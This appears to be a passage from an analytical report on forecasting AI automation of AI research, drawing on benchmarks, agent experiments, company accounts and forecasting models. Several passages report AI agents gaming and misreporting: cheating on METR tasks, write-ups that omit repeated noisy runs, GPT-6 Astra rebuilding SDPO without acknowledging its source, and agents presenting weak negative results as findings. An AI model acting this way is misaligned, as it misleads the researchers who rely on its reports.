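Yin and colleagues also tested open-ended conversation, where answers aren't simply right or wrong. They varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with a known one or from a reward model, a second AI trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference model's on two sets of requests.

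| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Checked answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Checked answer | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
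| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training a model on mathematics with checked answers produced a large improvement in conversation. Measured in log-odds, the improvement was about two thirds of that from training on conversation directly, on both sets of requests. More training with checked answers didn't close the gap. Another model, trained this way on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3% and 65.0%, almost the same as the model trained only on mathematics.

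Research judgement might behave in the same way. Practice at coding and mathematics would then improve it somewhat, but further improvement would need training that rewards good judgement itself. Nobody has shown this for research. The experiment covered only single responses to chat requests, which another AI judged. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different AI judge, the ranking stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9% for mathematics training and 21.9% for chat training.

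Rewarding good judgement directly would be slow. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs used about 61,000 scored responses and took roughly three hours. A laboratory with 100 teams, each choosing a new direction every six months, would get 200 results a year and need about 300 years to collect 61,000. It could instead ask experts to compare proposals, as the makers of reward models do with chat responses. That would be much faster, but the model would learn what experts approve of, which isn't always what works.

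### Removing hacking data from a large model

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and practice might transfer better in larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese AI company Moonshot released in October 2026, provides some evidence. Moonshot built it by giving additional training to Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the text and the reinforcement learning exercises in this additional training, but kept general programming, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

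Moonshot also trained a version of the model without cutting its hacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives both versions' scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 2.25 |

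Measured in log-odds, the released model made nearly three quarters of the improvement without training on the hacking material. Other training evidently improves hacking a lot, as we would expect if finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same abilities as writing and debugging one. Leaving out the hacking material still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That difference equals about five months of progress at the rate METR's figures imply for software tasks, which is 1.8 in log-odds a year.

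This is a much better comparison than most benchmark data allow, because the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ mainly in the material removed. But K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and a filter can miss useful material. The result therefore shows how much a model can improve at a skill without much further direct practice, not whether it could have acquired the skill without any practice. Hacking is also close to programming, and a program can check whether an attack worked, while neither is true of choosing a research direction.

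The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics. A developer can apparently catch up on the best-known tests while still trailing in other areas.

### Does it matter whether AI can check its own work?

If developers have to invest in each skill separately, the easiest skills to improve should be those where answers are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, argues that easy checking helps both during training, when developers can reward correct answers, and afterwards, when the model can test its own work and keep fixing it. A bad decision halfway through a long project then does little damage, because the tests reveal it.

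In spring 2026 Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100 times longer, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He thought time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's. With the 20-fold estimate, time horizons on the easily checked tasks are 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work, a gap of five to six doublings. At four months per doubling, ordinary work lags by about two years. Greenblatt expected progress on the easily checked tasks to accelerate, which would widen the gap in time horizons.

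Part of the factor of 20 may come from how people measure task length. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* points out that a large team could finish many such projects even if each person worked only briefly and knew little about the whole. A project that would take one programmer a year might be closer to thousands of short tasks. If so, AI's success at it is weaker evidence that AI can do a year of connected research.

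In 2026, another researcher looked for the effect of checking within METR's own data and found almost none. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and grade the task on about 25 properties, including whether the AI could easily check its score, whether it could improve in small steps, and whether the task resembled its likely training data. The researcher then compared these grades with the residuals, averaged over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three combinations of properties, which the researcher had named as the most promising before seeing the full results, had small effects, and one of these was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The only single property with a detectable link to the residuals was whether known methods were enough to solve the task, and that link was barely detectable, on one of three measures.

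An advantage as large as Greenblatt's would be hard to miss if it applied within METR's tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which at METR's average slope would raise success from 50% to 93%. But the researcher still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the analysis might not have detected it:

- METR can score all of the tasks automatically, and most involve software, so they differ much less than research tasks do.
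- Yes-or-no grades are crude, some definitions were vague, and the researcher checked only a few of GPT-5.4's grades.
- Errors in the human times affect the residuals, and so does cheating, because a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly.
- Several properties may matter together and overlap in complicated ways.

Differences in task length may also explain some of the disagreement. Checking and fixing helps most when a project has many steps that can go wrong. METR's tasks take at most about 30 hours, while Greenblatt's examples would take people months or years. It is still unclear how much checking matters, because the negative result has wide margins of error and Greenblatt's estimate relies heavily on his own trials and judgement.

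Greenblatt is less optimistic about research than about software. He thinks only a small part of current AI research is both easy to check and needs few new ideas. Examples include writing an efficient version of an experiment from an exact specification, building some internal tools, and testing different prompts. Most other experiments are expensive to run, or need judgement to design and interpret. He finds that this judgement transfers poorly between fields and improves much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. He thinks it comes from direct practice in a field or from better pretraining, and that pretraining improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He also thought pretraining might speed up in 2026, and OpenAI's loss figures suggest that it did.

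Measured progress may not reveal whether judgement is lagging. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up since 2024, but warns that this may not apply to tasks that are harder to check than mathematics and programming. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that skill at such tasks can build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly, which is consistent with a logistic curve. A rise from 1% to 10% in the share of a model's research ideas worth pursuing increases the log-odds by 2.4, as much as a rise from 10% to 55%. A researcher might hardly notice the first improvement, because they would still have to throw away nine ideas out of ten.

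## Studies of AI systems doing AI research

An AI system can be good at one part of a research project and bad at another, so a direct test has to specify which part it covers. In June 2026, Epoch AI compiled its list of more than sixty research tasks, partly so that tests could do this. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists them as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, includes catching problems in training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping AI services stable for customers.

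### Epoch AI's ratings

Epoch AI's researchers rated each task by how much they think current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
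| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A spread of ratings at one date shows that AI has progressed unequally across tasks, but not how long the weaker tasks will lag. Suppose writing experiment code rates 4 and choosing the next experiment rates 2. The second task could reach 4 in eight months or in eight years. Rating the same tasks every year would give some idea of the pace, although the steps between ratings aren't equal. Going from 4 to 5 takes much higher reliability, because at 5 nobody has to check the work. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgement, which they call quite subjective.

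The share of tasks with a rating of 5 would be a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times, and it split tasks that need taste especially finely because people disagree about them. Disputed tasks therefore probably make up a larger share of the list than of working hours. The list may also include tasks that AI could skip, such as writing memos to summarise findings, which AI systems might share another way.

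The pace of research depends more on how many hours of work are automated than on how many tasks are. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on interviews with eight researchers, whose descriptions suggest that forming hypotheses and planning take little time compared with coding and debugging. One researcher thought that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, which by Amdahl's law would make them at most 2.5 times faster. Another thought such an AI would save only hours or days in a project of several months.

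### Research with a score to improve

Most tests of AI research give the AI a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these tests. In CORE-Bench, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) reproduce published results from the original code and data. In PostTrainBench, they have a fixed time to improve a small language model's score on a set of questions.

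AI agents do very well at some AI research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat skilled people at making a model the size of GPT-2 train faster, and at using a weaker model to help train a stronger one. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 also gets near-perfect results on RE-Bench. A rating of 4 or 5 seems reasonable for a laboratory task that amounts to making a program faster without changing its output.

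Inventing a method is harder, even with a score to guide the search. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks from 12 fields of machine learning. In each, the agent must devise a better method and implement it by changing a limited part of the code, and a program compares the result with experts' results. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026) calls the results discouraging, although AI can already break some human records by trying an enormous number of variations.

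Low scores on complete projects can also come from failures that accumulate over several steps. *EXP-Bench*, an older benchmark, has 461 tasks drawn from 51 AI papers. The agents tested scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as its design or its code, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments. This gap could arise even if whole projects pose no special difficulty. An agent that gets each of four independent steps right 27% of the time would get all four right 0.5% of the time.

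The same arithmetic makes later progress look sudden. If success on each step rose from 27% to 90%, success on complete experiments would rise from 0.5% to 66%. At the pace of progress on METR's software tasks, this would take less than two years. A laboratory that tracked only finished experiments would see almost no improvement for a while, then most of it at once.

### Rediscovering a training method

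*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that covers more of the research cycle. Agents had to find a new technique for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, by thinking of ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next. Epoch AI compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

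GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 125 AI chips for a day. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing technique, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the changes the task allowed, it achieved 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

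These agents had a score to work towards, so the lack of one can't explain their failure. But the score was noisy. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of 20 runs will score about 51.9 on average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

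Someone at the laboratory would therefore have to check every result, which reduces the time saved. An agent that runs 50 experiments overnight is much less useful if a researcher needs a week to find out which of them worked.

Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, even though people had already made the method work. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

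The experiment covered only one technique, and a different one might have been easier to rediscover. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Epoch AI plans to repeat the experiment. A second round would be more useful than the first for predicting dates because it would show how fast the percentage is rising. Without that rate, 15% of a human improvement can't be converted into months.

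### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent worked on each question for six days and wrote a paper, which one or more of the original authors then reviewed.

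Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and could delegate work to helper agents. Each had access to the web, a computer, GPUs for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the language model. The researchers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no hints about the research.

| What the reviewers scored | Personas | Table data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
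| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged the GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and wrote code to reproduce every result. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. In Owen's interviews two years earlier, only two of the eight researchers expected that agents could implement experiments from a plain description by 2029. Both groups were mostly too pessimistic about engineering, which AI has since largely mastered. That is a reason to be careful with confident claims about other parts of research that it hasn't mastered.

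The agents were weaker at testing ideas than at coming up with them. Their first hypotheses closely resembled the ones the authors had started with, and the personas paper's highest score was for originality. But the agents tried the most ambitious hypothesis first, on a small or artificial dataset, and moved on to something safer when it failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each agent ended up presenting a weak negative result as a finding.

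Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake when it dropped SDPO. In both experiments, the agents could run a test but were bad at deciding how much a failed test should count. They apparently found it easier to come up with plausible hypotheses than to interpret the experiments, whereas Toner and colleagues rank conducting experiments as easier to automate than ideation. AI may therefore master research tasks in a different order than people expect, which makes it harder to guess which task will come last.

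More money would not have helped these agents, because both stopped with more than half of their language model budget unspent. They might have done better if they had made better use of criticism. Their AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human authors, and one complained of "hand-picked" traits, as the human reviewer did. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the experiments that the reviewers had criticised.

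If AI can already recognise bad research, a developer could use its verdicts as a reward in training. Judgement could then improve quickly, without waiting months to see how each project turned out. This is probably the best reason in the study to expect a short lag. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

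Peer review by people is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors knew their subject much better than most reviewers do. However, they knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

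The study covered only two questions, which is too few to estimate a success rate for AI research in general. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If most of these companies' progress comes from improving well-defined measures, AI could speed it up a lot while still failing at open-ended projects like these.

### Progress on tasks that need judgement

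To estimate a lag, researchers need results on the same kind of task at different dates. Few such results exist for research judgement, but METR's evaluation-design task is one example. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than they would need in their own work.

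This is evidence that judgement improves along with other abilities. The argument for a long window would be much stronger if AI had made no progress on a task while its time horizons on software tasks doubled several times. But two grades a year apart are weak evidence of how much further AI has to improve, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

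Epoch AI's tests on its own work also show improvement. Ho tried to automate his job there in February, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks, including planning research projects, on which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% in October. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the October score gives credit for parts of a task. A colleague may still have to redo a plan that meets two thirds of the requirements.

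### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have better models and far more computing power than outsiders, and their staff know how to use both. Their own accounts could therefore show automation that public experiments miss, although the companies also have reasons to emphasise it.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The other 12% or so would count as fully autonomous, a 5 on Epoch AI's scale. Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

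In the 88% figure, a change counts as needing a human whether an engineer typed one sentence of direction or worked on it for a week. AI could therefore have halved the engineers' workload without altering the figure much. The steady index is better evidence against a large speedup, though faster research might take months to appear in a finished model.

By the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His remark is hard to reconcile with the October account unless the effect had grown quickly or he was counting help that AI was already providing in October. The remark also comes from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a measured index.

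In one example from OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after receiving a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. Improving a small model with established methods is much closer to PostTrainBench than to inventing SDPO, so the example fits the outside experiments reasonably well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also says that the amount of text its models generate per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This shows heavier use, but the researchers did not necessarily get twice as much done.

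Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's 88%, because the two companies are counting different things. An agent makes dozens of small choices during a project, such as which setting to vary next, while a person may make one choice about whether to do the project. If that one choice determines the value of the other fifty, people could be exercising most of the judgement while making only 2% of the decisions. Anthropic limits its claim to incremental work between major changes of approach.

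The most thorough outside assessment of a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

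Automated engineering alone could explain roughly a doubling in the rate of progress, even if AI had not automated research judgement. If AI's work caused just over half of the extra progress, and algorithms originally supplied 46% of all progress, as in Tadepalli's model, research would have to go about 2.1 times as fast as before. By Amdahl's law, AI must then have taken over at least 52% of the original research time. Owen's interviews suggested that running well-defined experiments and fixing bugs might make up close to that share, about half of a researcher's hours.

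If AI caused all of the doubling, research would have to be 3.2 times as fast, and AI would need to have taken over work that used to fill at least 68% of research time. That would be harder to explain without some automation of planning and interpretation. The next doubling would provide better evidence. If people still do a third of the original work, research can't be more than three times as fast as it was originally, so acceleration well beyond that would mean AI had begun to take over decisions too.

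### The comparison with mathematics

In 2026, AI also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. About 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If research abilities improved closely together, we might expect AI that can do this to match a recent paper on post-training.

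| | Navier–Stokes | Epoch AI's post-training task | Two unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | OpenAI's agents | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Resources | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | One main agent per question for six days, with helpers |
| How people judged success | Computer-checked proof | Score from training runs | Review by original authors |
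| Result | Solved | Sol: 15% of the human gain. Fable 5: no gain | Both papers rejected |

AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics but failed to match work that people find easier and that ordinary research teams finish in months. This is hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's strict assumption that the time a task takes a human expert determines whether AI can do it. A looser one-factor model can account for this by treating mathematics as easier for AI than its human difficulty suggests, but the adjustment would have to be very large.

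The comparison is less clear because the models and budgets also differed. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes effort used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent's time. The main agent in each of Kirgis and colleagues' projects had six days, about one six-thousandth as much. Nobody has tried giving 10,000 agents an open question about AI.

Such a large effort is worthwhile in mathematics because a computer can reliably check a proof. As an illustration, suppose each of 10,000 agents has an independent 0.05% chance of finding a proof, although real agents presumably share their work. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%, and the checker discards the failures with almost no work. At the same success rate, 10,000 papers on an open-ended AI question would include about five good ones, and a laboratory would need experts to find them.

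A score for AI research falls somewhere between these cases. It lets a program compare attempts, but each comparison requires a training run. At one GPU-hour per attempt, trying 10,000 methods once each would take more than three times the budget that Epoch AI gave each model. It would also create thousands of chances for a useless method to get the best score by luck. Proof checking doesn't have this problem with luck, since rechecking an invalid proof doesn't make it valid.

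AI's work in mathematics weakens one explanation for its failures in AI research, that it can't come up with anything new. The Unique Games Conjecture is a long-standing problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI's AI-generated proof of it uses a construction that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz calls completely new. That kind of originality is at least possible when the AI can find out for certain whether an idea works.

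The Navier–Stokes result is good evidence that AI can complete a very hard research project, but much weaker evidence that it could have chosen which project to start. Mathematicians had already identified the problem as important and stated exactly what would count as a solution. Even the choice of method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

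A fairer test would give the same agents the same budget for two problems that experts consider equally hard, one with a proof checker and one without. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether agents learn to solve the second kind of problem months or years after the first.

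## How forecasting models treat the width of the window

None of these studies estimates when the automation window will end. To estimate that date, forecasters choose a measure of capability that they can project forward and a curve that converts it into the share of research AI can do. They have mostly had to guess how far the measure must rise for AI to go from doing a small share of the work to doing nearly all of it.

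### Davidson's gap in effective compute

The approach goes back to Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which uses a measure called effective compute, the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and how much it would take for 100%, then interpolated between the two. His best guess was that 100% would take 10,000 times as much as 20%, or four orders of magnitude more, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

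Davidson says the evidence on the size of this gap is weak, and different sources give different estimates. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements that big might cross the gap, which gives about five orders of magnitude of training compute. Data on human brains give a smaller estimate. A brain 10% bigger goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points, so by a heroic extrapolation, one ten times bigger would add 120. An AI model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute, which gives only about two orders of magnitude.

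In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that the brain comparison treats intelligence as one-dimensional, ignoring the possibility that AI, relative to people, is far better at some tasks than at others. So some of the evidence for a narrow gap already assumes a single general ability. He gives farming as a counterexample. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks their ancestors did in 1700, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest.

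He also gives a reason why the gap could be narrow even if the tasks don't depend on a single ability. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and firms usually take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do a fifth of it. If AI improves too fast for firms to reorganise, it may have to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before it can readily do any large part of it.

Davidson estimated that, without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years to cross. A gap of two orders would take two or three years, because companies could cover the first order quickly by devoting more of the world's chips to a single training run. His full model, in which AI speeds up research as it improves, gave five years for the four-order gap. When he varied all the parameters, the median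 window for software and hardware research was 4.3 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 1.6 to 14.6 years.

A wider gap can also make the window end earlier. If the compute needed for 100% stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20% sooner, so it starts helping with research earlier.

### The time horizon in AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses METR's time horizons to forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast was made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months, and asked how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder.

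Jurkovic's answer was six weeks of work and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback. The table converts their answers into waiting times, excluding any speedup from AI doing research.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
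|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Lifland's low estimate) | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's high estimate) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic amounts to 28 months if doublings continue at a steady pace, but only eight months if they get faster. Lifland gave each kind of growth a 45% chance.

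Their assumed pace has been fairly accurate. It implies an 80% horizon of about six hours in November 2026. METR's 50% horizon was about a working week at that time, so its 80% horizon was perhaps eight hours. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from then, it will reach Jurkovic's requirement in about a year and a half and Lifland's in nearly three and a half years.

Neither date marks the end of the window for research as a whole, because the definition covers implementing experiments but not devising or choosing between them. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have research taste at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company, but did not require it.

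The other method starts from the point when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, and adds the estimated months needed to overcome each remaining difficulty at the 2024 rate of progress. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Remaining difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
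| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months. In the simulations, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the sizes of the gaps a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap is large, the others probably are too. This makes both very short and very long windows more likely, rather than narrowing the window, because errors in the individual gaps cancel out less. With seven equally uncertain gaps, a correlation of 0.7 makes the total more than twice as uncertain as it would be if the gaps were independent.

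### Separate curves for coding and research taste

In December 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters released a successor, the AI Futures Model. It uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to do all of a company's coding, and a logistic curve to estimate the share it can do before then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, notes that this curve levels off at 105% by default. The curve therefore crosses 100% at a definite level of capability, so the model can give a date when coding is fully automated.

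Research taste is a separate ability in the AI Futures Model. AI has some level of taste when it finishes automating coding, and that level rises with effective compute until it matches the best human researchers. The length of the last part of the window depends on the starting level and the rate of improvement. The developers estimated that rate from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

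Suppose the best researcher's taste is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and AI gains one standard deviation of taste with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, roughly what Kwa assumes for early 2026 (a fivefold gain from algorithms and 2.6-fold from computing power). If AI has median taste when it finishes automating coding, it needs another 2.8 years to match the best researcher, or two years if it starts at the 80th percentile. One of the developers expected a gap of about a year, from 2030 to 2031.

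Although the model separates the two abilities, both rise with the same effective compute. Taste can start behind and improve slowly, but it can't stall while computing power and algorithms keep improving. The model is therefore closer to one factor with an offset than to two independent factors.

The forecast date for automating coding depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing that one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for very long tasks to settle the parameter's value.

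### One curve for all of AI research

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It applies one logistic curve to all of AI research:

share automated = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × ln(E / E₅₀)))

E is effective compute, and E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks. The width of the window depends on v, which Kwa calls the automation velocity. The share of tasks AI can do rises from 50% to 73% when the natural logarithm of E increases by 1/v. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and calls his parameter values basically educated guesses, based on other models and asking around.

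Going from 20% to 99% raises the log-odds by 6.0, so ln E has to rise by 6.0/v. The next table compares this rise with Davidson's gap, using 13-fold annual growth for both.

| Model and setting | Increase in effective compute | Years at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, narrowest gap | 10 times | 0.9 |
| Davidson, best guess | 10,000 times | 3.6 |
| Davidson, widest gap | 100 million times | 7.2 |
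| METR, 1/v = 1.5 | 8,000 times | 3.5 |
| METR, 1/v = 4.2 | 80 billion times | 9.8 |

(Unlike Davidson's, METR's figures cover only AI research, and here they end at 99%.)

Kwa's narrowest window is about as wide as Davidson's best guess, even though Kwa's model includes only one ability. His curve never reaches 100%, so the width depends heavily on which percentage the forecaster picks as the endpoint. Going from 90% to 99% takes 1.4 years at the fast setting and 3.9 years at the slow one, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes nearly as long.

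The years in the table assume steady growth. In Kwa's simulations, automation speeds up research, but software improvements get harder to find and the supply of computing power grows more slowly after 2029. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date changed substantially only when he varied v or the rate at which software improvements get harder to find. With the other parameters in their usual ranges, the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6.

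Researchers could estimate v by measuring the automated share of research at two dates. If the share rose from 20% to 37.5% in a year of 13-fold growth, 1/v would be about 2.9. But Kwa could only place the share between 25% and 50% in January 2026, a range of 1.1 in log-odds. A year of 13-fold growth would raise the log-odds by only 0.6 at his slow setting and 1.7 at his fast one. With two such rough measurements a year apart, researchers could barely distinguish the settings.

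### Do long coding tasks teach research judgement?

Kwa leaves out a separate curve for research taste partly because he sees its early stages as continuous with the planning that coding requires. Lifland makes a similar argument for a short lag between automating coding and automating research planning. Coding projects that take months are rarely well defined, and the engineer has to interpret vague goals and choose between designs long before anyone can test the result. An AI system that can finish such projects must already have learned to work with little feedback, so it should be able to plan research soon after.

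This argument has a large effect on Lifland's estimate for working without outside feedback. He assumed that learning to do massive coding projects would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap. If AI learned nothing about vague work from long projects, his six-month estimate would become one to five years.

Lifland and Jurkovic also record his doubts. Progress on tasks that are easy to evaluate had repeatedly surprised him, but it had affected real work less than he would have expected. He thought AI might keep improving at these tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, a method that would help less where there is no way to tell what worked.

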